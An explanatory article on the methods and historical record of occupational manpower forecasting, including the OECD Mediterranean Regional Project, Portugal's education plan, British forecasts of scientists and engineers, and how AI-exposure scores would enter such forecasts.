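# Manpower forecasting, its record, and projections of AI's effect on occupations

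## How an occupational forecast is put together

Manpower forecasting estimates how many workers an economy will need in each occupation at some future date. Governments took it up after the Second World War, mostly because engineers, doctors and teachers take years to train and ministries had to decide early how many places to open. According to *Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries* (Hughes, 1993), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) worked out the usual method in the 1950s. The labour economist Herbert Parnes then extended it from jobs to schooling, and in the 1960s the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, used his version to draw up education plans for six countries in the Mediterranean Regional Project. The forecasts were not accurate enough to steer the output of schools and universities, as planners had hoped, and after the early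 1970s forecasters in most rich countries offered their figures as career guidance and background for policy.

Forecasters kept using this arithmetic after the change of purpose. Hughes found in 1993 that most agencies still worked within the 1950s framework, and BLS reports in the *Employment Projections* chapter of its handbook that its basic method has changed little since the late 1970s. Economists who study AI's effect on occupations need the same arithmetic if they want to state a number of jobs.

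### The chain of ratios

The forecaster starts with the output of the whole economy and multiplies:

> workers in an occupation = total output × the industry's share of output × workers per unit of output × the occupation's share of the industry's workers

The forecaster does this for every industry that employs the occupation and adds up the results. The last ratio is the staffing pattern, which older texts call occupational coefficients. An education planner also multiplies by the share of the occupation's workers who have a given kind of schooling. Willems (1996), in *Manpower Forecasting and Modelling Replacement Demand*, sets out Parnes's procedure in much this form. The product is true by definition for a past year, but forecasting a future year requires a separate assumption for each term.

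The figure for total output can be calculated from the labour supply or set as a target. In what Hughes calls an onlooker forecast, the forecaster starts from the population, estimates how many people will want jobs, assumes an unemployment rate and a level of productivity, and calculates the output they could produce. A policy-conditional forecast starts from a growth target and estimates the workforce needed to meet it. Parnes started from the target. If the economy falls short of it, every figure derived from it will be too high, even if the forecaster makes no mistakes about jobs.

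The split of output among industries depends on what people buy as they grow richer, on trade, and on what industries buy from one another. Forecasters who fix these shares in advance assume that a shortage of some kind of worker will not shrink an industry by raising its costs. They usually project workers per unit of output, the inverse of labour productivity, by extending its past trend. This assumes that technology will keep changing at about the same pace, regardless of how fast output grows or what workers cost.

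The data are thinnest for the staffing pattern. Most countries learn which occupations each industry employs from a census every five or ten years, so forecasters have only two or three observations from which to estimate a trend, as Hughes (1994) points out in *An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries*. Wilson (2004), in *Developing a National Skills Forecasting Tool for South Africa*, identifies the United States as the exception because BLS surveys employers every year about the occupations of their workers. Parnes suggested that a country could instead borrow the pattern of a more advanced economy or of the most modern firms. But a 1970 OECD study found very different proportions of skilled workers in countries at the same level of development, which greatly weakened the case for borrowing.

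Parnes defended fixed patterns by arguing that a given output per worker largely dictates the technology, and the technology dictates the kinds of workers needed, at least in broad categories. He granted that employers can produce the same output with different mixes of workers, but still described the idea of a manpower requirement as "more a technological than an economic one". His view assumes that wages do not affect the requirement.

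Parnes thought the present share of workers in an occupation with a given qualification was the most useful guide to future schooling needs. If 80 per cent of engineers now hold degrees, the planner assumes that 80 per cent of future engineers will need them. He admitted that this treats the present mix as the right one. Willems regards the conversion from jobs to schooling as the weakest part of the early models. A country's clerks may have finished secondary school because clerical work requires it, or because many people with secondary schooling were looking for work, and the share is the same in both cases. A planner who treats that share as a requirement may be projecting the last decade's supply of school-leavers.

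### A worked example

A hypothetical industry produces $1bn a year at $50,000 per worker, so it has 20,000 workers, of whom 1,000, or 5 per cent, are engineers. A forecaster expects output to grow by 60 per cent and output per worker by 25 per cent, and assumes the engineers' share will not change. Output actually grows by 50 per cent, output per worker grows by 45 per cent, and the engineers' share rises to 6 per cent.

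| | Base year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $1bn | $1.6bn | $1.5bn |
| Output per worker | $50,000 | $62,500 | $72,500 |
| Workers | 20,000 | 25,600 | 20,690 |
| Engineers' share | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Engineers | 1,000 | 1,280 | 1,241 |

The forecast of engineers is 3 per cent too high, which a ministry would count as a success, but the forecast of the whole workforce is 24 per cent too high. The forecaster put output 7 per cent too high and output per worker 14 per cent too low. The workforce forecast is output divided by output per worker, so both errors raise it. The forecast share of engineers in the workforce is a sixth too low, which cancels nearly all of the error for engineers but not for other workers. The industry employs about 4,900 fewer of these other workers than forecast, so a government that had built trade schools for them would have planned for too many.

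Freeman (1979), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Fixed Coefficient "Manpower Requirements" Model, 1960-1970*, splits the change in an occupation's employment into three parts: the effect of its industries' growth with staffing patterns held fixed, the effect of changes in staffing patterns with industry size held fixed, and a usually small term for the two changes combined. Wilson calls the first two the industrial effect and the occupational effect. In the example, the forecaster expected 280 more engineers, all from the industry's growth. The actual gain was 241, of which 34 came from the industry's growth, 200 from engineers' higher share of its employment, and 7 from the combined term. The forecaster got the number nearly right but missed the occupational effect.

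The offset may not be pure luck. If higher output per worker goes with a different mix of workers, as Parnes argued, a forecaster who underestimates productivity will often underestimate the engineers' share too. These two mistakes cancel for engineers but add up for an occupation whose share falls as productivity rises.

### Openings from growth and from replacement

A forecast of 1,280 engineers is not enough to tell how many to train, because employers also have to replace those who retire, leave the labour force for other reasons or move to a different occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts openings as the net change in jobs plus these separations. An engineer who takes an engineering job elsewhere does not count as a separation. A 2026 BLS factsheet, *Employment Projections concepts*, gives examples of imaginary occupations. One grows by 7,000 jobs in ten years and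 has about 2,000 openings a year. Another loses 5,000 jobs and has 20,000 openings a year. These figures imply that about 205,000 people leave the shrinking occupation over the decade and about 13,000 leave the growing one. In most American occupations, separations provide many more openings than growth does.

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 engineers in the example leave before the target year. The forecaster would announce 580 openings, and the true number would be 541. The forecast is then 3 per cent too high on the number of engineers, 7 per cent too high on openings and 16 per cent too high on new jobs. If a ministry used the forecast to plan admissions, an audit that compares only levels of employment will make it look more accurate than it was for that purpose.

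Parnes's planner then estimates supply by taking the graduates already at work, subtracting those who will leave, and adding those the universities will produce anyway. From the gap between supply and requirement, the planner works out how much the annual number of graduates needs to change, and then how many student places that requires. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects openings but not how many people will be available to fill them.

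### What wages and prices do to the ratios

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with another when their relative wages change. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent rise in engineers' pay relative to technicians' leads employers to use about 2 per cent fewer engineers per technician. At zero, employers keep the same mix whatever the wages. A forecaster who fixes the staffing pattern regardless of wages is assuming an elasticity at or near zero. If the elasticity is high, a shortage of engineers raises their pay a little, firms use technicians instead, and the shortage fades without any new university places. A gap between requirement and supply threatens output only when the elasticity is low.

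Freeman estimated how employment varied with relative pay across 254 American occupations between 1960 and 1970. A 10 per cent rise in an occupation's relative pay went with a fall of between 4 and 9 per cent in its employment, depending on the sample and the statistical method. Fixed staffing patterns, which assume no such response, still tracked the decade's changes fairly well, and Freeman attributes this to how little relative pay moved. Changes in employment varied across occupations two to three times as much as changes in pay, so employers had only a modest reason to alter their mix. By the same reasoning, the patterns would hold less well in a decade when relative pay moved a lot.

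The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity customers buy when the price changes by 1 per cent. It links output and productivity, which the chain treats separately. Suppose output per worker rises by 45 per cent and the price falls in proportion, by 31 per cent. If the elasticity is 1 (ignoring the minus sign), customers buy 45 per cent more and the industry employs as many people as before. If it is 0.5, they buy 20 per cent more and employment falls by 17 per cent. If it is 2, they buy 110 per cent more and employment rises by 45 per cent. A forecaster who takes output and productivity from different sources is therefore assuming a value for this elasticity, perhaps without noticing.

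### Forecasts, projections and their errors

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, while a projection shows what would follow from stated assumptions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calls its figures projections, and the technical note to its *Employment Projections* for 2025–35 lists assumptions that include full employment in the target year and technical progress in line with the past. Parnes's requirements differ from both, since they give the workforce a country would need to reach a target, whether or not anyone expects it to do so. Strictly, a projection is not wrong merely because its assumptions failed. But students and ministries act on these figures as if they were forecasts, and an auditor has to separate errors caused by a failed assumption from errors caused by a bad ratio.

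One way to check the later links in the chain is to put the true figures into the early ones. In the example, applying the 5 per cent share to the true workforce of 20,690 gives 1,034 engineers, which is 17 per cent too few, so correcting the workforce figure alone makes the forecast of engineers worse. Freeman ran this test on BLS data, applying the staffing patterns of 1960 to each industry's actual employment in 1970. The calculation correctly predicted whether an occupation's share of all jobs would rise or fall in 177 of 254 cases. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in employment was 0.50, or 0.66 with more weight on the large occupations. Because the calculation used actual industry totals, which no forecaster in 1960 could have known, it tests only the staffing patterns.

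A figure of this kind needs to be compared with a naive forecast, which follows a simple rule such as "the same share of jobs as today" or "the old trend continues". Freeman's fixed staffing patterns came closer to the actual shares of 1970 than the rule that every occupation would keep its 1960 share. In the worked example, a rule of no change in numbers gives 1,000 engineers, which is 19 per cent too few, so the forecaster's 1,280 was closer. For the whole workforce, the same rule gives 20,000, which is only 3 per cent too few and much closer than the forecaster's 25,600.

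To judge many occupations at once, auditors use the mean absolute percentage error. They take each occupation's error as a percentage of the actual figure, drop the sign and average the results. Hughes gives 10 per cent as a common standard of accuracy. Every occupation counts equally in the average, whatever its size. In the example, the error is 3 per cent for engineers and 25 per cent for everyone else, which averages to 14 per cent. Weighting by employment gives 24 per cent, because 94 per cent of the workers are in the group with the larger error. Often, though, bad forecasts for very small occupations pull the unweighted average up. Hughes also found larger average errors where forecasters had split the workforce into more occupations, presumably because errors within a broad group cancel.

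### Where exposure to AI enters

Estimating how a new technology affects an occupation requires a description of the work. In the United States, that comes from O*NET, the government's database of each occupation's tasks, abilities and work activities. Its 2020 edition covers 1,016 occupations and has task statements for 923 of them. O*NET also rates tasks by importance, relevance and frequency. An occupation's AI exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up its tasks. Researchers rate each task, or match the tasks to records of what people use AI systems for, and combine the results into a score for the occupation.

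The score affects a forecast only by changing workers per unit of output, the staffing pattern, or both. If engineers spend 40 per cent of their time on tasks that an AI tool would let them finish in half the time, the same engineering work takes 20 per cent fewer hours, and the forecast falls from 1,280 engineers to 1,024. Their share of the workforce falls from 5 to about 4 per cent, but output per worker in the whole industry rises by only 1 per cent because engineers are so few.

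Converting the score into a headcount meant assuming that every employer would adopt the tool and that engineers would do nothing else with the hours they saved. The score includes neither assumption, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), tells users that its categories are not forecasts of employment, productivity or adoption. The calculation also held the industry's demand for engineering work constant. If cheaper engineering led firms to order 25 per cent more of it, they would need 1,280 engineers again.

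## The Mediterranean Regional Project, 1960–75

The Mediterranean Regional Project was one of the first attempts to plan a country's schooling with the chain of ratios. In the early 1960s the OECD helped Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia estimate how many school and university places they would need by 1975 if their economies grew as their governments intended.

The project began with a request from Portugal. Francisco Leite Pinto, an engineer who became education minister in 1955, drew up an ambitious plan for schooling in 1959 but knew the Salazar dictatorship would not pay for it. Lemos (2014) describes in *A OCDE e a mudança de paradigma nas políticas públicas de educação* how Leite Pinto instead proposed a joint study to the OECD's predecessor. Portuguese specialists would do the work, which reassured a government suspicious of foreigners, and the organisation would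 review it and share the cost. It had run an office for scientific and technical personnel since 1958, partly in response to Sputnik. The organisation extended the scheme to five more countries with low incomes, large farm workforces and few trained people.

According to *Background and Objectives of the Mediterranean Regional Project*, the project also reflected a growing belief that education contributes to economic growth, which was the theme of an OECD conference in Washington in 1961. Each government was to appoint a team of five or six economists, statisticians and education specialists to report on the country's school needs for the next fifteen years and the cost of meeting them. The OECD supplied consultants and regularly brought the team directors together.

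### Why the planners did not leave it to the market

An engineer takes years to train, and a country that wants many more engineers must first find teachers and build faculties. Employers' demand can change much faster. When engineers are scarce, their pay rises and more students choose engineering, but by the time they graduate there may be too many. Pay then falls and fewer students choose it. Economists call this cycle a cobweb. *The Manpower Approaches to Educational Planning* (Teklu, 1976), a thesis on Ethiopia's use of these methods, gives it as a reason for planning. Teklu adds that most poor countries lacked the institutions a labour market needs, so planners had to decide how much of the country's resources education should get.

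Planners in richer countries had made a similar case in the early 1950s. According to Hughes, they feared lasting shortages of workers in science, education and health, alongside a surplus of poorly schooled workers in farming and construction. They thought forecasts would match supply to demand more smoothly than markets alone. They also expected steady growth and trusted governments to steer the economy closely. The case for forecasting is stronger for doctors than for clerks, whom a firm can train in months, but the project used much the same procedure for both.

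Planning fifteen years ahead also made the forecasts worse, because errors grow with the horizon. Willems notes that this became known as the paradox of manpower planning, because schools must be planned long in advance but long forecasts are the least reliable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which had developed the method in the 1950s, also published a projection for 1960–75. It covered 162 occupations and was mainly for career guidance. Errors in the BLS projection could mislead students, whereas a ministry that followed wrong figures from the project would build the wrong schools.

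### From a growth target to school places

The Bureau's arithmetic stopped at occupations. The version that Parnes wrote for the project in 1962 had eight steps and ended with enrolments.

The planner first listed the country's workers by industry, occupation and schooling, then projected the 1975 labour force from the population of each age and sex and the share of each group likely to want work. In Teklu's algebraic statement of the method, the total number of workers required at all levels of schooling cannot exceed this labour force. If it did, the planner would have to lower the growth target or assume higher productivity.

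The third, fourth and fifth steps applied the chain of ratios, turning the growth target into jobs in each industry, splitting those jobs among occupations, and converting occupations into schooling. For teachers and medical staff, whose numbers depend closely on the size and make-up of the workforce, Parnes allowed a predetermined coefficient instead of a share taken from past trends or from a richer country.

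The remaining steps dealt with supply. Parnes thought it extremely difficult to forecast how many people would enter each occupation, because people with the same schooling take different jobs and few countries had data on who went where. He therefore advised planners to estimate supply by level of schooling. To estimate losses, they compared the number of people working in each age group with the number expected to be working in the next age group five years later. If 100,000 men aged 55 to 59 are working now, and 70,000 men aged 60 to 64 are forecast to be working in five years, the estimated loss is 30,000. Planners spread these losses over the levels of schooling, which assumes that graduates retire or die at the same rate as labourers of the same age and sex.

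The project asked each team to work out the enrolments needed to close the gap between supply and requirements, and the number of teachers and buildings this would take, with a timetable and annual budgets.

Because the planner calculates the number of new graduates from the difference between two much larger numbers, small errors in the growth target become large ones at this stage. A simpler model by the economists Jan Tinbergen, Hector Correa and H. C. Bos makes this easy to see. It skips occupations and ties the number of workers with secondary schooling directly to output, in periods of six years:

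> new entrants needed = workers needed at the end of the period − workers remaining from its start

If the target is growth of 5 per cent a year, output rises by 34 per cent in six years, and so does the number of workers needed. Tinbergen and Bos assumed that 10 per cent of the existing workers would retire or die in that time, so schools must supply new entrants equal to 44 per cent of the starting number. At a target of 6 per cent, they must supply 52 per cent. One extra point of growth therefore raises the number of workers needed after six years by 6 per cent, but the number that schools must turn out by 18 per cent.

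The model also includes teachers, who need higher education themselves. At 25 students per teacher, every 100 new places require four more graduates as teachers, and training them requires more places.

### Portugal's plan

The Portuguese team began work in November 1959 and presented its report in April 1964. It did not use the OECD's method. According to Lemos, its reasons concerned the fourth and fifth steps. The team held that nobody could say which mix of occupations suited an industry at a given level of productivity, because technology would change too much in fifteen years and countries defined occupations too differently for Portugal to copy a richer country's mix. It also thought nobody could say what schooling each occupation required, because school certificates stood for different lengths and kinds of study in different countries. Portugal's statistics were also incomplete and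 sometimes inconsistent.

The team's survey of workers also suggests a difficulty in treating the existing schooling in each occupation as the requirement. In 1960 about 20 per cent of the Portuguese workforce was illiterate, and another 67 per cent had left primary school without its certificate. A planner using this method would have concluded that most Portuguese workers would still not need to finish primary school in 1975.

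The team instead assumed a better-educated workforce and worked back to the enrolments needed to produce it. It projected population and employment to 1975 and estimated how many existing and future graduates would still be working. It assumed that compulsory schooling would increase from four years to six starting in 1965, that illiteracy would disappear by 1975, and that fewer pupils would fail. For most types of schooling, it assumed that the number of graduates would grow by a constant percentage each year. The table shows the resulting plan as an index, with the 1945–60 level set at 100.

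| Level of schooling | Average yearly enrolment, 1960–75 | Graduates, 1960–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 111 | 202 |
| Secondary, first cycle | 1,124 | 663 |
| Secondary, second and third cycles | 560 | 471 |
| Primary-teacher training | 403 | 215 |
| Intermediate technical schools | 887 | 587 |
| Higher education | 251 | 233 |
| All levels | 189 | 286 |

The largest figure, an elevenfold rise in the first cycle of secondary school, follows from the assumption about compulsory schooling and would have been much the same whatever growth rate the government hoped for. Primary enrolment was to rise by 11 per cent while the number of pupils who finished doubled, because the team expected far fewer to repeat a year or drop out. In 1961/62 about 216,000 of the 880,000 primary pupils were repeating a year. Of every 100 pupils in the fourth class in 1950/51, 18 went on to secondary school, 5 completed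 it and 2 took a university degree.

The plan for intermediate technical schools comes closest to a manpower argument. Only 0.4 per cent of the workforce had been to one, and Portugal had two intermediate technicians for every three senior ones, whereas industrial countries had between three and six for each senior one. The team thought international comparisons of this sort unreliable. To produce 5.87 times as many graduates as in the previous fifteen years, with steady growth through both periods, these schools would have had to increase their output by about 12.5 per cent a year, doubling it every six years.

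A later education minister, Inocêncio Galvão Teles, said at the report's presentation that the government could not simply adopt it as a plan, because education had higher purposes than producing goods. Lemos nevertheless credits the project with Portugal's turn to educational planning and the extension of compulsory schooling. If so, its main effect on policy came from an assumption the team made about schools, which was not based on a forecast of jobs.

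### Hollister's evaluation

In 1967 the economist Robinson Hollister evaluated the project for the OECD. According to Willems's summary, Hollister wanted to know whether manpower requirements affected education at all, but nobody could say what enrolments would have been without the plans, so he looked instead at why a country's educational requirements change. The labour force may grow, employment may shift towards occupations that use more schooling, or workers within the same occupations may have more schooling than before. A manpower forecast is most useful when the shift between occupations matters most, but Hollister found that the change within occupations mattered most.

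A hypothetical country has a million workers in 1960, 10 per cent of them in skilled jobs. Half of the skilled workers and 5 per cent of the others have finished secondary school, a total of 95,000 people. A planner assumes that by 1975 the labour force will grow by 10 per cent and skilled jobs will rise to 14 per cent of the total, and that 60 per cent of skilled workers and 10 per cent of the others will need secondary schooling.

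| Reason for the change | Extra workers with secondary schooling |
|---|---|
| Larger labour force | 9,500 |
| More skilled jobs | 19,800 |
| More schooling within the same jobs | 62,700 |
| Total | 92,000 |

The forecast of industries and occupations accounts for 19,800 of the 92,000. Most of the rest comes from the assumption about schooling within jobs, which rests on the planner's judgement. If the planner keeps the same forecast of jobs but assumes half as large a rise in schooling, to 55 and 7.5 per cent, the total falls by a third, to 60,650.

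Hollister's finding does not show whether the work had come to need more schooling or employers had hired the better-schooled people who applied. If the work had changed, planners should try to forecast the change, but if it had not, extending the trend only projects families' past choices about schooling. Hollister wrote that "basic doubts would be raised" about the approach as planners then practised it. He did not test how they forecast supply, so his results apply only to their forecasts of manpower requirements.

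### Substitution between workers

None of the eight steps uses wages, so under this method a country that trains fewer graduates than the plan requires must miss its growth target. Teklu points out that this implies near-zero elasticities of demand for skills.

The effect of a shortfall depends on the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers. Suppose a plan calls for 1,200 graduates, the country trains 1,000, and the number of other workers is as planned. If the elasticity is 0.1, graduates' relative pay must rise about sixfold before employers make do with 1,000. If it is 1, pay must rise by 20 per cent, and if it is 2, by about 10 per cent. At the higher values the country can come close to its output target with 1,000 graduates, so the 1,200 was not a requirement in the planners' sense.

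Some economists compared countries and concluded that the elasticity was high. As Freeman describes their reasoning, the supply of educated workers differed greatly between countries while their relative pay differed much less, as one would expect if employers switch readily between kinds of worker. This evidence is ambiguous, because relative pay will also stay within a narrow range if people train for, or move into, whatever work pays best, even when employers are inflexible.

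Freeman's own estimates for American occupations took some account of supply, and his model explains how fixed staffing patterns can track employment even when employers do respond to pay:

> change in employment = (*s* × demand shift + *d* × supply shift) ÷ (*s* + *d*)

Here *s* is the elasticity of supply, or how readily workers move into an occupation when its pay rises, and *d* is the elasticity of demand for those workers. The demand shift is the change in employment predicted by applying fixed staffing patterns to the growth of industries. If supply does not shift on its own, employment changes by exactly the predicted amount when *d* is zero, and by close to that amount when *s* is large, since workers then move in before pay has risen much. With a demand shift of 20 per cent and *d* at 0.6, employment grows by 17 per cent if *s* is 3, but only 7 per cent if *s* is 0.3.

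Freeman thought that American workers moved easily between occupations. That helps to explain why fixed ratios worked in the United States, but it weakens the case for planning, because mobile workers do not need a ministry to direct them fifteen years ahead. Workers in southern Europe may have been less mobile, but the estimates do not cover them.

The model also shows how a forecast can look accurate because planners acted on it. Suppose planners forecast that a country needs 40 per cent more engineers, and the ministry trains that many, when at unchanged pay employers would want only 20 per cent more. With *s* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.6, employers hire 33 per cent more engineers, and engineers' relative pay falls by about 22 per cent. Auditors comparing headcounts would find the forecast only 5 per cent too high, and the next planner would treat the higher share of engineers as the industry's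 requirement. The fall in pay would be the only sign that the country had trained too many.

### What became of the targets

Enrolments in OECD countries grew very fast. At the Washington conference of 1961, the OECD estimated that over the following decade the number of pupils and students would have to rise by 18 per cent at ages 5 to 14, 94 per cent at ages 15 to 19 and 83 per cent at ages 20 to 24. These figures seemed almost out of reach at the time, but Lemos reports that actual growth exceeded them. Families' demand for schooling would have produced the same growth, so it does not show that employers needed the extra graduates. Hughes records that in the 1970s educational planners began to look for forecasts of families' demand instead of trying to balance the supply of each occupation.

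The OECD acknowledged in 1976 that planning from manpower estimates, as governments had applied it, had failed. According to Lemos, the reasons it gave for the failure were the same ones the Portuguese team had given in the 1960s for not using the method.

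## National manpower plans checked against what happened

By 1976, when the OECD conceded that its style of planning had failed, economists had already checked many other forecasts against events. The best-known check, *The practice of manpower forecasting* (Ahamad and Blaug, 1973), came from a research unit at the London School of Economics and appraised ten forecasting studies from Canada, the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Thailand, Nigeria and India. According to Hughes's summary, the reviews of this period showed that the forecasts were inaccurate and that the links between schooling, training and occupation were far more complicated than planners had assumed.

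Average errors could hide large errors for individual occupations. For the French plan of 1966–70, Hughes gives an average error of 10 per cent across 105 occupations, right at the usual limit, but individual errors ranged from minus 63 to plus 21 per cent. A ministry deciding how many chemists to train needs an accurate forecast for chemists. The French planners were also forecasting only four years ahead, which is less time than it takes to open a faculty and graduate its first students.

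Richard Jolly and Christopher Colclough reviewed African manpower plans in 1972 and found that planners had concentrated on what they could easily count, such as the numbers leaving schools and universities, and had accounted less fully for training and informal education. A plan could therefore predict the number of graduates correctly and still misjudge how many people could do the work.

*Forecasting skilled-manpower needs* (Youdi and Hinchliffe, 1985) covered eleven countries for a UNESCO institute, and the method of the Mediterranean project was still dominant. Willems notes that the book gives more attention to labour supply than Ahamad and Blaug did. Youdi described how planners revised an assumption when supply and requirements came out far apart, perhaps about productivity or about how many people would want work. The published figures agreed only because of these revisions.

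George Psacharopoulos, a World Bank economist who had written the French chapter for Ahamad and Blaug, gave the harshest verdict. In *From manpower planning to labour market analysis* (1991) he wrote that the art of manpower planning was "certainly in disarray". He argued that unemployment among school-leavers had worsened despite the plans, and might have been lower if nobody had made a forecast. The reviews support his claim of disarray much better than his claim about the effect of forecasts, since nobody knows how many school-leavers would have been out of work without the plans, just as nobody could tell Hollister what enrolments would have been without them.

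### Britain's forecasts of scientists and engineers

Britain made official manpower forecasts through the 1950s and 1960s, and critics attacked their assumptions in Parliament. In 1956 a committee of the government's scientific advisers recommended that Britain double its output of newly qualified scientists and technologists to 20,000 a year within ten to fifteen years. By March 1961 ministers expected to reach that figure in about 1964, eight years after the recommendation, according to a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1961).

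The committee also underestimated supply over shorter periods. It had thought that at most 36,000 people could qualify in 1956–58, but 41,000 did, according to Commercial Motor's *Future Shortage of Qualified Men*. Manufacturers still had 6,000 vacancies at the start of 1959, and the committee thought that the 51,000 or more people due to qualify in 1959–61 would not meet employers' needs.

In October 1961 the committee revised its forecast and now expected supply and demand to be close to balance by 1965, with a possible surplus afterwards. The Guardian's headline was *Surplus of scientists forecast for 1970* (1961). MPs debated the forecast two months later, and Hansard (1961) records how the committee had made it. For each industry, the committee multiplied the workforce it expected in 1970 by the share it expected to be scientists and engineers. It assumed that most of these shares would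 double between 1959 and 1970, and that shipbuilding's would quadruple. It also assumed that the chemical industry as a whole would reach the share its most advanced firms already had, which is one of the methods Parnes suggested for choosing a staffing pattern. On these assumptions the number of scientists and engineers in industry would grow from 76,200 to 163,500.

Most of the forecast increase came from the assumption that the shares would rise. If every share exactly doubled, the forecast implies that the industries' total workforce would grow by only about 7 per cent. In that case, 76,200 of the 87,300 extra scientists and engineers come from the higher shares, 5,550 from the growth of the industries alone, and 5,550 from applying the higher shares to the added workforce. The table shows how the total changes with each assumption.

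| Assumption about 1959–70 | Scientists and engineers in industry, 1970 |
|---|---|
| Committee's forecast | 163,500 |
| Shares double, industries do not grow | 152,400 |
| Shares rise by half, industries grow by 7 per cent | 122,600 |
| Shares stay the same, industries grow by 7 per cent | 81,800 |
| Numbers keep growing by 8 per cent a year, as in 1950–59 | 177,700 |

The committee forecast each industry's employment directly, so output and productivity do not appear separately. An error in either could affect the results only through the size of the workforce, and even a forecast of no growth would have lowered the total by only 7 per cent. An error in the shares could have been several times as large.

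The opposition MP Arthur Skeffington thought the forecast too low, partly because it fell short of the trend. He took as proof that even the best firms wanted more scientists the rise in technical managers at ICI, the chemicals company, from 15 to 16 per cent of staff between 1951 and 1960. This evidence is weaker than he supposed, because a rise of one percentage point in nine years suggests that the share grows slowly once it is high. That fits the committee's assumption that large firms like ICI were close to saturation.

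Skeffington's criticism of the supply forecast was stronger. The committee had assumed that enough school-leavers would be willing and qualified to study science, though 800 of 990 schools in one inquiry were short of mathematics teachers. For the forecast to be met, the number of students on advanced technology courses also had to rise from 8,000 to at least 26,000, but the government had announced only about 14,000 more places.

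Supply and demand did not balance when the committee first expected. By January 1965 it was forecasting a balance in 1970, and an MP quoted in Hansard (1965) doubted even that, since many science departments lacked qualified applicants and were running well below capacity. According to *Shortage or Surplus of Engineers* (1973), government and industry worried about a shortage throughout the 1960s and about a surplus only from around 1971. Some people thought the surplus would be temporary too. These sources record opinions rather than measure unfilled demand, but they suggest that shortage turned to surplus about six years later than the committee had first expected.

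A count of the scientists at work in 1970 would not have shown whether the committee had judged demand correctly. A low count could mean that firms needed fewer scientists than forecast or that universities had produced too few. Changes in scientists' relative pay would help distinguish these explanations, but the committee's calculation did not include pay.

The forecast of balance was also sensitive to the assumed growth in industrial demand. Denzil Freeth, the junior minister who defended the forecast, offered the reassurance that private industry employed less than half of all scientists and engineers, so its demand would have to be more than 10 per cent higher to raise the total by 5 per cent. But if the shares in industry had risen by half instead of doubling, industrial demand would have been a quarter lower and total demand roughly an eighth lower, enough to turn the forecast balance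 into a large surplus.

### Wrong growth, fixed ratios and missing wages

Planners in other countries made much larger errors about growth. Hughes reports that forecasts for France and West Germany in the 1970s went wrong because they greatly underestimated how much the first oil shock would change the structure of both economies. Jolly and Colclough's review supports treating the growth rate as the most important single variable in manpower planning. If a plan assumes 6 per cent annual growth for ten years and the economy grows at 4 per cent, the plan's forecast of workers will be 21 per cent too high and its forecast of new jobs 65 per cent too high, even if every ratio is correct.

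Occupational forecasters are not solely to blame for this, since they usually take the growth rate from someone else. Hughes compares their record with that of macroeconomic forecasters, who had many more resources but also had very mixed results. A planner can publish requirements for several growth rates, but the ministry still has to pick one before building anything.

The criticism of fixed ratios is separate, because a planner can forecast growth correctly and still misjudge how employers will staff their firms. Youdi's review named as one of the Mediterranean method's most crucial assumptions that employers can substitute almost none of one kind of worker for another. Willems thinks forecasters could solve this problem, and cites models from the late 1970s onwards that include substitution.

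Psacharopoulos had taken a more moderate view in 1981, when he studied the manpower needs of Indonesia's energy sector. He saw a use for the method in narrow technical specialties where other workers could not easily take over. He saw less use for it with accountants, because the energy sector could hire them from other industries, and accountants trained for energy work might leave for other industries.

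Claudio de Moura Castro, replying to Psacharopoulos in 1991, accepted much of this. He saw no reason to guess how many plumbers or welders a country would want in ten years, since it could train them quickly. But nuclear engineers, he argued, take ten years to prepare, plus the time needed to create the courses, so a country that waited for their pay to soar before setting up training "would be in trouble".

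The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly the labour market adjusts. Hughes contrasts economists who expect pay and retraining to remove a shortage quickly with others who think adjustment is slow. Hans Heijke, of the Dutch research centre that forecasts the country's labour market, was among those who thought it slow. He described the labour market as many separate markets, divided by occupation and training, which are seldom in balance and often swing between shortage and surplus.

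Surveys of European employers give some support to Heijke. The European Community's index of recruitment difficulties rose from 2 in 1982 to 5 in 1986, while unemployment rose from 13.0 million to 15.6 million. By 1990 the index had reached 9, with 12.5 million people still unemployed. If workers had moved easily between occupations, employers should have found hiring easier in 1986 than in 1982. These figures show that mismatches can last for years, but not that a forecaster could have predicted in 1982 which skills would be scarce in 1990.

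Neugart and Schömann (2002), in *Employment Outlooks*, explain why pay may respond slowly to shortages and surpluses. Some firms pay more than they need to so that staff work harder or stay longer. Others keep pay steady through good and bad years, and unions and employers often settle wages only every year or two. Workers who mistake a permanent fall in demand for a temporary one may also wait for their old jobs to come back. Slow adjustment weakens the claim that wages would balance the supply of workers with demand without a planner. It also makes the planner's figures harder to check, because it is hard to tell a shortage from a surplus by looking at pay if pay does not follow scarcity.

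### Supply that responds, and employers who ask for more

Hughes points out that forecasting requirements and supply separately often produces large projected gaps that may never appear, because people and firms react before the target year. Students may avoid a subject after reading forecasts of a surplus, and employers may find new uses for plentiful graduates.

The British forecast of 1961 allowed for neither reaction. It counted demand for scientists and engineers only in their own professions, leaving out management, administration and sales. Freeth argued that firms would want scientists in those jobs too, once they could be sure of finding scientists to hire. If he was right, the surplus scientists would have found other work, but a forecast that defines demand by job title would still have shown a surplus.

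The Federation of British Industries surveyed more than 1,000 firms and found that 13 per cent of posts in their research departments were vacant in 1959. Skeffington thought that this contradicted the forecast of balance by 1965. Employers know their business, but they lose nothing by saying that they want more staff, so they may exaggerate. The Earl of Halsbury argued that each firm set its demands on the assumption that its competitors would not get everyone they wanted, and that if every firm got the staff it wanted, each would ask for more. The Conservative MP Sir Harry Legge-Bourke repeated this argument in the Commons.

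Freeth told MPs that government departments had consulted experts in several industries but that the 1961 forecasts were the committee's own. The committee had also refused to estimate how many scientists each industry "ought" to employ, because there was no standard for judging that. Firms may not predict their own hiring well. *Firm's Forecasts of Engineering Employment* presents data on how accurately 54 firms in the aerospace, electronics, chemical and oil industries forecast the number of engineers they would employ, and offers managers a simple model for improving such forecasts.

 

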